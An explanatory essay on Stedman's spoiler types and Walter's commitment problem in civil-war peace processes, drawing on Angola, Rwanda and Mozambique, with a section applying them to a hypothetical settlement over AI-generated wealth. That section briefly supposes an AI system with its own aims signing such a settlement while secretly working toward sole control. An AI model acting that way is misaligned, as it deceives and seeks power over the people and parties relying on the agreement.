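# Spoilers in civil-war peace processes and in settlements over AI-enabled abundance

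## What is a spoiler, and what would one be in a settlement over AI?

In research on civil wars, the usual definition of a spoiler comes from the political scientist Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997). A spoiler is a leader or party that believes the peace coming out of negotiations threatens its power, worldview or interests, and uses violence to undermine that peace. This excludes a party that campaigns against an agreement at the polls, and a gang that keeps robbing villages but has no view of the agreement. The concept may also help in thinking about a settlement that nobody has yet reached, over how to divide the wealth advanced AI could create.

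Stedman wrote after two peace deals had ended in disaster. In Angola in 1992, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of a UN-monitored election and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda, a three-year civil war had killed roughly 10,000 people by the time the two sides signed the Arusha Accords in 1993. Hutu extremists who rejected the accords then killed more than 800,000 in under three months. But some spoilers fail. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled on its commitments and threatened to return to war, but eventually accepted losing an election and disarmed.

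### Why a spoiler needs a peace

Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), a slightly different version of the article published by the US National Research Council, claims that "peace processes create spoilers". This is partly true by definition. A war may have rebels, bandits and terrorists, but there can be spoilers only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive peace agreement. South Africa had no peace process in this sense before 1990, when the government released Nelson Mandela and then publicly agreed with the African National Congress to negotiate. In Cambodia, talks went on for years, but Stedman counts the peace process as starting only when the parties formally committed themselves to the Paris Peace Accords.

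The other part is a claim about causes. The parties to a civil war rarely all come to value peace at the same time, and even when they do, they often disagree about its terms. A settlement usually denies some people what they fought for, and once it is signed, they have an agreement to attack.

Stedman admits that his threshold leaves some hard cases, such as whether the Bosnian Serbs were spoilers when NATO bombed them in 1995. They were if the commitment of the Bosnian government and the Bosnian Croats was enough to make a peace process. The Tamil rebel leader Velupillai Prabakaran is a doubtful case because he never signed the 1987 agreement in Sri Lanka, though Indian diplomats claimed that he had consented to it. Calling someone a spoiler therefore requires judging that a real peace process exists, and the outsiders who sponsor an agreement have an obvious interest in saying that one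 does.

### Custodians, and spoilers inside and outside the agreement

Stedman calls those outsiders custodians. A custodian is an international organisation, a single state or a loose group of states that oversees the carrying out of a peace agreement. In the 1990s it was usually the UN, except in Bosnia and South Africa. Stedman thought that custodians made the crucial difference between the spoilers who succeeded and those who failed, though he did not study what the local parties to a peace could do for themselves. A custodian can also be weak. The UN's envoy, for example, depends on member states for money, troops and authority, and some of those states may be backing the spoiler and slow to admit what it is doing.

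An inside spoiler signs the agreement but does not honour it. President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda signed the Arusha Accords but did not carry them out. The Khmer Rouge signed the Paris agreement, then refused to demobilise its soldiers and boycotted the elections. Inside spoilers tend to work by stealth, because they want the process to continue as long as it strengthens them against their enemy. They have to comply enough to look sincere without losing the ability to attack.

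Outside spoilers were left out of the agreement or chose to stay out, so they have no pretense of cooperation to keep up. They often assassinate moderates, stage massacres when talks make progress, and ally themselves with hardliners in the army and police. The Coalition for the Defence of the Republic (CDR), the party of Rwanda's Hutu extremists, was an outside spoiler. A party's tactics can change with its position. Savimbi's movement UNITA signed its peace agreement in 1991 and stayed in the process until it lost the election, after which it no longer needed stealth.

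Rwanda had both kinds of spoiler at once, which made each harder to manage. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Habyarimana installed the power-sharing government he had agreed to. He wanted the peacekeepers to stay, but the extremists wanted them gone. In January 1994 an informer had told the UN force of a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers in order to force a withdrawal. In Stedman's judgment, the UN's threat moved Habyarimana but emboldened the extremist CDR. Leniency is also risky, because a party that sees a rival cheat without penalty may start to cheat too.

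### The view Stedman opposed

Stedman set his account of failed settlements against an earlier one by the political scientist Barbara Walter. He cited her doctoral thesis, and her article on the subject appeared a few months before his. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, reported that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. She disagreed with scholars who attributed this gap to ethnic hatred or indivisible stakes, arguing that enemies in civil wars often do agree on terms. They held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars she counted, and in 94 percent of those cases they drafted at least a cease-fire, though many of the bargains then collapsed.

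Her explanation centers on disarmament. Two states that make peace keep their armies and withdraw behind their borders, so if one cheats, the other is not much worse off than before. The two sides in a civil war have to become one state with one army. They can delay disarming or do it in stages, but at some point each must give up the force that protects it, and each knows the other could simply wait for that moment to attack. A promise not to attack therefore offers little reassurance, even when it is sincere. A plan that is 95 percent safe may still look too dangerous when the remaining 5 percent is annihilation. This is a commitment problem because the deal would suit both sides, but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements in Rhodesia, said he would rather let the white leader Ian Smith have every seat in parliament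 while his own side controlled the army than the reverse.

An outside guarantee is the remedy if the problem is fear. Walter considers a guarantee credible when the guarantor has its own interest in keeping its word, has enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and visibly shows its resolve, for instance by stationing troops where the fighters assemble to disarm. The Rhodesian guerrillas signed the 1979 agreement only after Britain promised to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops.

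In Walter's data, all six civil wars with an outside guarantee ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, compared with only two of the other 35. The comparison is a little unfair, because in 24 of those 35 wars the sides never seriously negotiated. Among the 17 wars with talks, such settlements followed in all six with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without, which is still a very large gap. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also support her case, since the parties there had no organised armies of their own to give up. But six cases is a small sample, and Walter notes that she counted a massive foreign deployment as a guarantee if it brought peace. The outcome therefore helped determine how she coded the two strongest guarantees, both in Lebanon.

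Later work has mostly supported the link between outside forces and peace. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the statistical studies and found a strong relationship, though there is still much to learn about how, when and why peacekeeping works. Anjali Dayal, interviewed in the Ralph Bunche Institute's *How UN Peacekeeping Failures Shape Peace Processes with Anjali Dayal* (2021), points out that warring parties can see how the UN has performed elsewhere, and sometimes ask for its help without expecting a credible security guarantee. Presumably they want something else from it, in which case the guarantee cannot fully explain the link.

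Stedman raised a more basic objection, that some parties break agreements because they do not want to share power, rather than out of fear. Reassurance does not work on them, and even the best-designed power-sharing constitution is useless. He also rejected the opposite view, which he found in the work of Richard Betts, that everyone in a civil war wants total power. Parties in El Salvador, Namibia, South Africa and elsewhere accepted compromises and lived with them. If you had to lose a civil war, he asked, would you rather surrender to Abraham Lincoln or to Hafez al-Assad? He sorted spoilers into limited, greedy and total types by what they want and how far they will go to get it.

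The two accounts are closer than Stedman's framing suggests. Walter concedes in a footnote that no guarantee can end a war that the combatants do not want to end. She also reports that the parties' goals made no difference to the outcome, but this does not count against Stedman, because she recorded only whether rebels wanted to secede or gain autonomy, not whether a party would accept a share of power. Rwanda, Stedman's worst case, can also be read her way, since the signatories had hoped for a strong UN force to neutralise the extremists and the UN sent a smaller one than they had agreed on. Walter's account seems best read as explaining why parties who would prefer a deal still fail to keep it, and Stedman's as addressing what to do about a party that would rather not have one.

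### A settlement over AI

Both problems would come up if rivals tried to agree on how to divide the proceeds of advanced AI. The argument that they could agree comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler, who made it in a 2018 talk and then in a 2024 essay, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" joins "utopian" to the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred when at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off, and Drexler has in mind futures in which almost everyone is far better off than today.

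He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that grabs 90 percent of the new total still leaves the other poorer than it began, so the temptation to grab and the reason to resist both remain strong. Then he supposes that AI multiplies the stock a thousandfold. He also assumes that extra wealth matters less the more one has. He represents this with the logarithm of wealth, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

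Drexler draws the result as curves, but it can also be worked out in numbers. Suppose each party starts with half the stock, and an outcome's score is the natural logarithm of how many times richer it makes a party. After thousandfold growth, an even split makes each party a thousand times richer, for a score of about 6.9. A party that took 90 percent would score 7.5, and one that took everything would score 7.6. If a party that fights for everything and loses still keeps what it has today, which is a generous assumption, it scores zero. Fighting then beats the even split only if the chance of winning is above 6.9/7.6, or about 91 percent. With growth of just 50 percent, the threshold is about 37 percent, so even the weaker side might fight. A real war could also destroy much of the prize or leave the loser with nothing, which makes fighting a worse gamble. Drexler is describing this risk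 when he says in the talk that "greed brings risk".

On a logarithmic scale, going from half to everything is worth the same whether the total is tiny or vast, because it always doubles a party's wealth. Abundance therefore raises what a greedy party stands to lose without shrinking the reward for greed. Drexler acknowledges this but adds a psychological point, that a person living on $100,000 a year cares a great deal about reaching $200,000 and much less about whether a windfall comes to $100 million or $200 million. He also says that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single choice about the whole expansion. If the growth arrives in instalments of 50 percent and the parties bargain over each one separately, every round may look like the 37 percent case.

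Drexler names other limits. Some people want to be richer than their neighbours, and more wealth for everyone only partly satisfies them. He says the wish for power over others "remains problematic". He also argues that stable defences are possible even between parties with very unequal resources, but he leaves most of that argument for elsewhere. The argument matters a great deal because Walter's commitment problem arises here too. A share of future wealth is a promise, and whoever controls the most capable AI may later be able to stop paying.

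Drexler describes a prospect that could change what parties want, but he does not draft a treaty. In 2018 he said that policy discussion had no room for the idea, and he hoped that unofficial diplomacy would have draft agreements ready when governments took it seriously. Under a shared-abundance settlement, each party would get a guaranteed share of the wealth that advanced AI creates and, in return, give up trying to gain sole control. No one has announced such a settlement, so by Stedman's rule there are rivals but no spoilers yet.

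An AI system with its own aims could refuse or break such a settlement, and so could a state or company that controls advanced AI. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists among the problems advanced AI may bring a new population of very capable agents whose goals may differ from ours, and tension between states over who controls the technology or receives its benefits.

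Like a faction in a civil war, a state or company might hold out because it fears the others will cheat or because it wants to dominate them. It might also sign and secretly keep working towards sole control, much as an inside spoiler keeps its best troops out of the disarmament camps. But states and companies are made up of people, and most people value the second billion less than the first. This may not be true of an AI system. If it values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, the 91 percent figure does not apply to it.

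## How do limited, greedy and total spoilers differ?

Stedman classifies spoilers mainly by their goals and secondarily by their commitment, meaning how much loss and risk they will accept before giving up. He took this distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Commitment does not always match the scale of the goals. A movement may accept terrible losses for a few modest aims, or seek control of the whole country but give up when its losses grow too large.

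Goals vary because parties want power for different purposes. A party that means to subjugate an ethnic group permanently needs far more power than one that wants equal rights for its own people. As evidence that goals differ, Stedman cites Roy Licklider's estimate that 81 percent of twentieth-century civil wars over identity that one side won outright did not lead to genocide. This is weak evidence about goals, because a winner can want all the power without wanting to kill the people it defeated.

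### The three types

A limited spoiler has bounded demands, such as recognition, redress of a grievance, basic security for its followers or a share of power. "Limited" refers only to how much the party wants, so it may still refuse to bargain any of these demands away and make heavy sacrifices for them. It can join a peace settlement if the other parties can accept its demands, but sometimes they can't. For example, two parties with limited goals can't reach a deal if each insists on governing the same province.

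A total spoiler seeks exclusive power and has fixed preferences. Its leader sees the world in all-or-nothing terms and often wants total power in order to transform society according to a radical ideology. It may sign an agreement, but only to gain an advantage in a fight it intends to continue. Stedman adds that these leaders often have "pathological tendencies" that make them unfit for compromise, so he defines the type partly by personality. He concedes that this raises the question of how much personality matters compared with circumstances. Critics have since argued that the types are less stable than he supposed.

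A greedy spoiler falls between a limited and a total one. Its goals grow when costs and risks are low and shrink when they are high. It may start with limited goals and ask for more when nobody stops it, or start with total goals and settle for less when the war goes badly. Stedman's wording is not entirely consistent. In his main text, high costs make a greedy spoiler scale back, but in a note he describes it as willing to incur high costs and risks to reach its expanded goals. The most sensible reading is probably that all greedy spoilers respond to costs, but some will bear higher costs than others before scaling back.

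Stedman applied the labels to five parties from the 1990s. He classed RENAMO in Mozambique as limited, and the Khmer Rouge and Rwanda's CDR as total. He classed UNITA in Angola as greedy, along with the State of Cambodia, the Phnom Penh government that the Khmer Rouge had been fighting. He based the labels on whether a party would have settled for less than everything, which he judged from evidence of its intentions at the time, and not on its brutality or the damage it did. RENAMO was nicknamed the "Khmer Rouge of Africa" and UNITA took Angola back to war, yet he counted neither as total.

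### Greedy without greed

The word "greedy" can mislead because Stedman borrowed it from Glaser (1992) and changed its meaning. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser classified states by motive and called them greedy if they wanted to expand for reasons other than their own security. A "not-greedy" state is satisfied with its existing borders, though it may still start a war if it thinks it needs more territory to be safe.

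Stedman calls a spoiler greedy if its demands expand when it can get away with more, whatever its motive. A militia that keeps claiming more land because it is terrified of its neighbours would therefore be greedy in Stedman's sense but not in Glaser's, while a total spoiler that wants to rule for the sake of ruling would be greedy only in Glaser's. Glaser also allows that a state can be both greedy and insecure, each to varying degrees.

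The difference affects policy. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state is harder to handle because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Stedman thinks even a greedy spoiler has legitimate security needs, which coercion alone ignores. A reader who applied Glaser's meaning of "greedy" to a civil war might rely on deterrence alone where Stedman would combine it with reassurance.

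### When the leader changes

Whether a party can change type depends on who is behind its spoiling, which Stedman calls the locus of the problem. If it is the leader, a new leader may be enough to turn even a total spoiler into a limited one. Stedman says a negotiated settlement in Rhodesia became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as leader. He also says the government of South Africa, which then ruled Namibia, became willing to carry out the Namibian peace process partly because President P. W. Botha was incapacitated and replaced. Observers of Cambodia similarly argued that the Khmer Rouge would never accept a negotiated peace as long as Pol Pot was in power.

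Sometimes a leader's followers are the obstacle to peace. Habyarimana was reluctant to carry out the Arusha Accords because he feared his own followers would attack him, and a more conciliatory president would have faced the same danger. GSDRC, a research service at the University of Birmingham, claims in its summary of Stedman's article that a spoiler driven by its followers cannot change type. Stedman does not go that far, and there is no obvious reason why followers could not tire of a war too.

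The examples are suggestive, but a change of leader rarely happens alone. Smith's departure was not enough in Rhodesia, where the guerrillas held out until Britain promised troops. In *Civil war termination*, the political scientists Fearon and Laitin (2008) studied 30 randomly selected civil wars and found some evidence linking changes in government leadership to the end of the fighting. They suggest that a new leadership may result from a sudden change in how much a side is willing to sacrifice, in which case the party's commitment changed before its leader did. In some of these wars, a change of leader led to victory for one side rather than a compromise. Fearon and Laitin found stronger support for another cause of wars ending, the arrival or departure of foreign help.

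### A strategy for each type

Stedman distinguishes three broad strategies that custodians use. Inducement means meeting a spoiler's demands for protection, benefits or recognition so that it joins or keeps an agreement. Socialization means setting norms of acceptable behaviour and using persuasion, rewards and penalties to get the spoiler to follow them. Coercion means punishing or threatening the spoiler, or reducing its capacity to wreck the agreement.

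He names two common forms of coercion. In the departing-train strategy, the peace process goes ahead on a fixed timetable whether or not the spoiler joins, and is protected from the spoiler. In the withdrawal strategy, the custodian threatens to leave unless the parties comply.

| Type | Strategy Stedman recommends | Main danger he sees |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Inducement, if the other parties can accept its demands; otherwise socialization or coercion | Threats or force may lead it to escalate |
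| Greedy | Long-term socialization, with some inducement to meet its security needs and, where necessary, coercion to limit its demands | Inducement alone encourages it to ask for more |
| Total | The departing-train strategy, or force to defeat it | Concessions strengthen it, failed threats add to its reputation, and withdrawal gives it what it wants |

Stedman called his findings provisional, and his five cases could not test every pairing of spoiler type and strategy. For example, none involved using force to defeat a spoiler, so he had no case to support that part of his advice on total spoilers.

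### What each type would settle for

A small calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and not Stedman's, makes the types more precise. Suppose that full control of a country is worth 1 to a party and getting nothing is worth 0. If the party fights, it wins full control with probability p and gets nothing otherwise, and it loses c from the fighting either way, so fighting is worth p − c on average. The party accepts a share x if u(x), the value it places on that share, is at least p − c. The smallest share it accepts is its reservation share.

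Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a similar set-up for wars between states. In his version, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the smallest share acceptable to a side with probability p of winning is p(1 − d). If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the smallest acceptable share is 0.40.

Now let p be 0.5 and c be 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.4. A limited party that needs 30 percent and wants no more accepts a share of 0.30 whatever p is, because victory could not give it anything better. A party with linear value, which economists call risk-neutral, values each additional percent as much as the last and needs 0.40. A party with square-root value, for which extra gains matter less and less, needs only 0.16, since the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. An all-or-nothing party places no value on a partial share, so it accepts one only if p is at most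 c, when fighting is worth nothing or less.

The table gives each party's reservation share at different chances of winning, with the cost of war held at 0.1.

| Party | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, needs 30 percent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Square-root value | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Linear value | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| All-or-nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear party shows Stedman's greedy pattern. Its demand rises from 0.10 to 0.60 as its chance of winning rises from 20 to 70 percent, but it falls from 0.40 to 0.20 at even odds if the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Any party that wants more and can estimate its odds will ask for more when it is stronger, and even the square-root party does so. Greedy behaviour may therefore be normal in a civil war and need not reflect a special kind of character.

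The same arithmetic suggests why concessions might lead a greedy spoiler to ask for more. If the linear party receives 40 percent of a country, including a port or a mountain pass, its chance of winning a later war may rise from 50 to 70 percent. It will then want 60 percent, although its preferences have not changed. Powell treats this as a commitment problem because the party cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. One of his examples is the bargaining over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

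A deal can still be possible when one side's demand grows. Two linear parties with equal chances each need 0.40, which leaves 0.20 to divide. If one side's chance rises to 70 percent, it needs 0.60 and the other needs only 0.20, which again leaves 0.20. This surplus is the combined cost of fighting, which the two sides save by making peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers this the central puzzle about war, because if fighting is costly, rational enemies should be able to find a bargain that both prefer. Limited parties can be harder to satisfy than greedy ones, because no division works if two of them each need 60 percent.

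No division satisfies an all-or-nothing party that has a fair chance of winning, either. But Fearon points out that rivals could in principle take turns or draw lots, and Powell argues that this leaves room for agreement even over an indivisible prize. The two sides could hold a lottery for everything, with the same odds that a war would give them. At even odds, the lottery is worth 0.5 to the all-or-nothing party, compared with 0.4 for war. But the loser must accept the result even though it could still fight.

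A winner-takes-all election is a rough real-world equivalent. Fearon and Laitin think both sides in Angola and Cambodia gambled on winning a UN-sponsored election because it could bring them to power faster and with fewer losses than war. Savimbi went back to fighting after he lost the election in Angola.

Distrust can make an ordinary party look like a total spoiler. Suppose the linear party thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other side will later take away its whole share. A promised share is then worth 70 percent of its face value, so the party needs about 0.57 instead of 0.40. If both sides doubt each other this much, their demands add up to more than the whole and no deal is possible. In this example, each side has to be at least 80 percent confident that the other will keep its promise before any division satisfies both.

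Fearon and Laitin model a government and a rebel group that can fight or try to share power in each round. They assume that power-sharing breaks down immediately and one side seizes full control, which they admit is a stark simplification. The winner may then want to eliminate the loser, because a surviving loser can go back to war. Sharing power therefore exposes both sides to an immediate risk of elimination, which a stalemated war at least postpones.

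They derive a condition for when both sides would rather try to share power, provided that the rebels are strong enough to credibly threaten to fight and the winner would find it worthwhile to eliminate the loser. In slightly changed notation, the condition is 2c ≥ sd + k(1 − sδ), where c is the harm a round of fighting does to each side, s is the chance that the round ends in stalemate, d is the harm per round of being the losing side, k is what the winner gives up to eliminate the loser, and δ is the weight the parties give to the next round relative to this one. If fighting does little harm and being the losing side does a great deal, the condition fails. Both sides then fight for total control even though each would value a secure share, and their wish to destroy the enemy is "a matter of prudence rather than passion".

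This could help explain Fearon and Laitin's finding that wars over central government rarely ended in power-sharing, even if most of the parties were not total spoilers. It also means that fighting for everything is poor evidence that a party wants everything.

Stedman's total spoiler has an all-or-nothing goal, which makes any partial share worthless to it, and is indifferent to cost, which amounts to setting c at zero. The calculation treats these two properties separately. An all-or-nothing party that counts a cost of 0.1 will stop fighting once its chance of winning falls to 10 percent. If it ignores costs, it will fight as long as it has any chance of winning. A limited party can also ignore costs. It will then fight for its 30 percent even against hopeless odds, but stop once it has that share.

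Stedman's advice on total spoilers assumes that inducement fails because the party wants everything, and that threats fail because it is insensitive to losses. A party with an all-or-nothing goal and an ordinary aversion to losses would reject every partial offer, but a strong enough threat could still deter it. Such a party doesn't fit clearly into any of Stedman's types. He might call it greedy, since it gives way under pressure, but the rewards he recommends for a greedy spoiler would not satisfy it.

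## When does giving a spoiler what it demands work?

Inducement can work only if a spoiler wants something that others are able to give. According to Stedman, a spoiler may say it is afraid and ask for protection, say the agreement is unfair and ask for more of the benefits, or say its cause is just and ask for recognition. The custodian has to decide whether the claim is true and how much it matters. This is hard because a party that only wants more of the benefits can easily say it is afraid.

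Some of these demands are easier to settle than others. Peacekeepers can calm a real fear, but a party can always ask for more money. Outsiders give up little by granting recognition, and they can withdraw it if the spoiler misbehaves, which they can't do with money it has already spent.

Stedman calls inducement the custodians' "default mode" because they often used it without asking whether it suited the spoiler. Sometimes they did little more than keep a place open at the negotiating table. During the Rwandan genocide, the UN and the United States spent two months urging the Presidential Guard, which was taking part in the killing, to agree to a ceasefire and resume talks with the mainly Tutsi rebels. Custodians in his study relied on inducement with UNITA, the State of Cambodia and RENAMO, and he thinks it worked only with RENAMO.

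### RENAMO in Mozambique, 1992 to 1994

RENAMO signed a peace agreement with the government of Mozambique in October 1992. It had made most of the country ungovernable but could not win the war, and it was losing its main supporter, South Africa. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, reports that the South African president, F. W. de Klerk, secretly met RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, in June 1990 and urged him to take peace talks seriously.

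UN peacekeepers arrived late, which gave both sides an excuse to stall. RENAMO kept stalling as they arrived and boycotted implementation of the agreement for three months. Aldo Ajello, the Italian diplomat who led the UN mission, tried to bring RENAMO back with recognition and money.

The mediators had told Ajello that Dhlakama wanted security but also craved legitimacy. He wanted people to see him as a Mozambican nationalist who had fought for democracy, not as South Africa's puppet. Many human rights advocates objected to treating RENAMO as a legitimate party, since it had killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight. But the leaders of neighbouring countries overcame their distaste and received Dhlakama as a national leader. Ajello and the foreign diplomats in Maputo, the capital, kept telling him that this status depended on his keeping to the agreement. Stedman counts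 this as socialization, because Dhlakama's idea of democracy did not yet include accepting defeat in an election.

The mediators had also promised to help pay for RENAMO's transformation into a political party. Italy gave Ajello a $15 million fund for this, which he could release gradually as RENAMO complied. Crawford (1994), reporting from Maputo that January, put the fund at $7.5 million, perhaps because it grew over time. Other donors also contributed, including Britain, which gave £500,000 according to the parliamentary record (Hansard 1994). Even $15 million is less than 2 percent of the roughly $800 million that Stedman says the UN spent on the peace process.

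*Why peace worked* (van den Bergh, 2009), a book based on interviews with more than 50 people involved in the peace, reports that nobody expected proper accounts for the money. Ajello wanted RENAMO's leaders to have a life in the city that they would not give up to return to the bush. The businessman Tiny Rowland, who had earlier paid RENAMO not to attack his company's installations, agreed to provide another $6 million to $8 million, depending on how well RENAMO kept to the agreement. He also let RENAMO use a four-star hotel in Maputo for a year.

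Soldiers as well as leaders might go back to fighting. An ambassador told Crawford that the greatest threat to the peace was the 20,000 officers and non-commissioned officers who would soon be out of work. Ajello proposed paying all demobilised soldiers for two years, with the government covering the first six months and donors the rest. Most received between $7 and $24 a month from a bank in the district where they had chosen to live. More than 92,000 soldiers, about 21,000 of them from RENAMO, directly received a total of $33.7 million, or roughly $365 each. Few wanted to remain soldiers. The two sides had agreed on a joint army of 30,000, but fewer than 12,000 people had joined by December 1994. The payments were an inducement to followers, and they left any leader who wanted to resume the war with fewer people to fight it.

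RENAMO's leaders kept asking for more. In June 1993, their chief negotiator, Raul Domingos, opened a donors' conference in Maputo with a veiled threat of war while the promised party funding was delayed. The conference ended the next day with pledges of another $70 million, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Donor Support*, part of a database on how parties carry out peace agreements. Those pledges were for the whole peace process, and RENAMO had a fair complaint about the delay, but it could easily have concluded that threats worked. Ajello also settled several disputes over assembling and demobilising troops by granting demands that went beyond the agreement.

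Some people on the ground did not take RENAMO's threats to return to war seriously. George Siemensma, who coordinated UN humanitarian work in two provinces, told van den Bergh that he did not believe the group had any real desire, or even ability, to do so. Threats were its main bargaining tool, since the rest of the world already recognised the government.

Ajello eventually lost patience, and in October 1993 he used a visit by the UN Secretary-General to threaten that the mission would leave. RENAMO renewed its commitments. But the threat became less believable as the election approached, because the UN had spent so much that nobody expected it to leave before the vote. The political scientist Michael Doyle calls this the "obsolescing bargain of peacekeeping", in which the UN has the most influence before it commits its money and troops. Ajello went back to relying mainly on inducement.

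Four months before the election, Stedman found that neither the UN mission nor the US embassy had a plan in case the loser rejected the result. Officials told him that "this is not Angola", because both armies would have demobilised fully by then. But each side still had several thousand troops in reserve. Neighbouring governments were more worried and began discussing what they would do.

RENAMO announced a boycott the night before the polls opened on 27 October 1994, blaming poor organisation. Its spokesman added that it was not threatening war (Maier 1994, *Boycott threat to Mozambique poll*). The next day, with voting under way, Dhlakama said he hoped the vote would be annulled and new elections held, The Independent reported.

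Diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa then warned him that they would not accept any obstruction of the election. The UN and the United States followed by appealing to his wish to be a legitimate democratic leader and promising to investigate any fraud. A British minister also wrote to him (Hansard 1994). Italy's ambassador told The Independent that the intervention of Robert Mugabe, by then Zimbabwe's president, was "really crucial". Rhodesian intelligence had set up RENAMO to fight Mugabe's guerrillas.

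Stedman's account of how the boycott ended leaves out what Mozambicans did. The national electoral commission argued through the night, and one of its RENAMO members pointed out that by law a party that wanted to withdraw had to do so at least 15 days before the vote. At seven in the morning the commission announced on the radio that it had unanimously decided to go ahead with the election. Long queues formed, even in some of RENAMO's strongholds. By the time Dhlakama gave up the boycott on the second day, many people had already voted.

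It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The neighbours' warning was probably believable, since Zimbabwe had kept troops in Mozambique until 1993. But the boycott was also failing, and Dhlakama got a promise of an investigation that he could present to his followers as a concession. He lost the presidential vote to the incumbent, Joaquim Chissano, by 34 percent to 53. RENAMO won 112 of the 250 seats in parliament, more than Dhlakama had expected, and its members took their seats.

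### UNITA in Angola, 1991 to 1993

The officials who said Mozambique was not Angola had good reason to worry about the comparison. UNITA and the Angolan government, run by the MPLA party, signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991. They agreed to gather their troops in camps, demobilise some, merge the rest into one army and hold elections, all within 18 months. The UN had a small budget and little authority, because the government saw a large mission as a threat to its sovereignty. By May 1992 the camps had processed about 70 percent of an estimated 160,000 soldiers, but only 6,000 had demobilised.

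The camps helped UNITA. Its troops stayed disciplined while government soldiers deserted or drank. UNITA also hid weapons and moved soldiers into parts of the country where it had not fought before. Savimbi's generals told him that a surprise attack could take the whole country, and in August he passed this view on to officials in Washington.

The accords guaranteed the loser of the election nothing, not even a few ministries or provincial governorships. Both sides had rejected power-sharing because each expected to win. Optimism about an election can cause the same problem as optimism about a war. In the earlier calculation, two parties whose value is linear in their share, and who each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning a war, will each demand 0.60 of the total, which is more than they can both have.

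In early September, when Savimbi's popularity seemed to be falling, a senior American diplomat and his Portuguese counterpart tried to arrange a power-sharing deal before the vote. Savimbi was enthusiastic. President Eduardo dos Santos showed interest in private but felt he could not commit publicly, and no deal was reached.

International observers judged the vote on 29 and 30 September free of fraud and intimidation, and an independent UN count matched the official result. Dos Santos received about 49.5 percent and Savimbi 40 percent. Since neither had a majority, the law required a second round within 30 days, so Savimbi still had a chance to win. But he claimed fraud, withdrew his generals from the new joint army and attacked across the country. The result showed how many Angolans supported him, but it gave him no reason to doubt what his generals had told him about the military balance.

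The UN condemned Savimbi for obstructing the election, while South Africa's foreign minister proposed setting elections aside in favour of a government of national unity. The United States, misreading how much Savimbi wanted, soon pressed the MPLA to share power with him. He kept fighting and avoided serious talks until November 1993, by which time about 300,000 people had died. He returned to negotiations only after the government had rearmed and retaken territory, the United States had recognised it, and the UN had imposed sanctions on UNITA.

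Stedman concludes that inducement made Savimbi more aggressive. That seems right for the concessions the United States sought after he had gone back to war, because they rewarded the attack. But a guaranteed share of power might have worked if dos Santos had offered it in early September. Savimbi might also have accepted it and then cheated. Nobody made the offer, so we can't tell from this case.

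A guarantee for the loser may not have been the decisive difference between Mozambique and Angola either. RENAMO also went into its election without a power-sharing agreement, although the United States had urged both parties to consider one. RENAMO had only a few thousand troops left and no prospect of a quick victory, while Savimbi had an intact army and believed he could win.

### Stedman's five conditions

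Stedman draws five conditions for inducement from the Mozambican case. The table compares how far each held in Mozambique and Angola.

| Condition | RENAMO, 1992–1994 | UNITA, 1991–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| The spoiler is limited | Yes, in Stedman's view, though experienced observers disputed it | No, he classes it as greedy |
| Outsiders agree on which demands are legitimate | Mostly, after several governments changed their view of Dhlakama | No, the US and South Africa sought concessions for Savimbi while the UN condemned him |
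| The custodian, acting with others, is the only source of rewards | Nearly | No, UNITA had diamonds and foreign suppliers |
| Socialization goes alongside the rewards | Yes | Very little |
| A credible threat limits what the spoiler can get | Yes, but late and mainly from neighbouring countries | Not until 1993 |

Nearly every condition was favourable in Mozambique and nearly every one was unfavourable in Angola, so these two cases can't show which conditions are necessary. *Lessons from Angola*, a study of the failed peace there, warns that what worked or failed in Angola might have a different result in Mozambique or Bosnia.

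Stedman weakens the case for his first condition. He says inducement might have brought Savimbi back if UNITA had been militarily weak in October 1992 and the outsiders had controlled all the rewards. Savimbi would have been just as greedy, so Stedman seems to accept that a greedy spoiler can sometimes be induced if it has few alternatives.

Leão (2007), in *Different opportunities, different outcomes*, attributes the different outcomes in Angola and Mozambique mainly to those alternatives. Angola has oil and diamonds, and UNITA saw the peace process as a chance to gain access to diamonds that would more than replace its lost foreign support. Mozambique's main minerals are coal and natural gas, which a guerrilla army can't easily dig up and smuggle out. Once South African support ended, RENAMO had no comparable source of income. The outsiders also had leverage over Mozambique's government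 because it depended on foreign aid, while Angola's wealth made its government much harder to pressure.

Leão notes that in 1975, when Portugal was about to leave Angola, UNITA was weak, lacked a strong foreign backer, and had everything to gain from a power-sharing deal, while the MPLA preferred a military solution. By the 1990s, UNITA had a powerful army and was reluctant to settle, while the MPLA stood to gain from peace. This reversal is hard to explain by saying that one movement was naturally more willing to compromise than the other.

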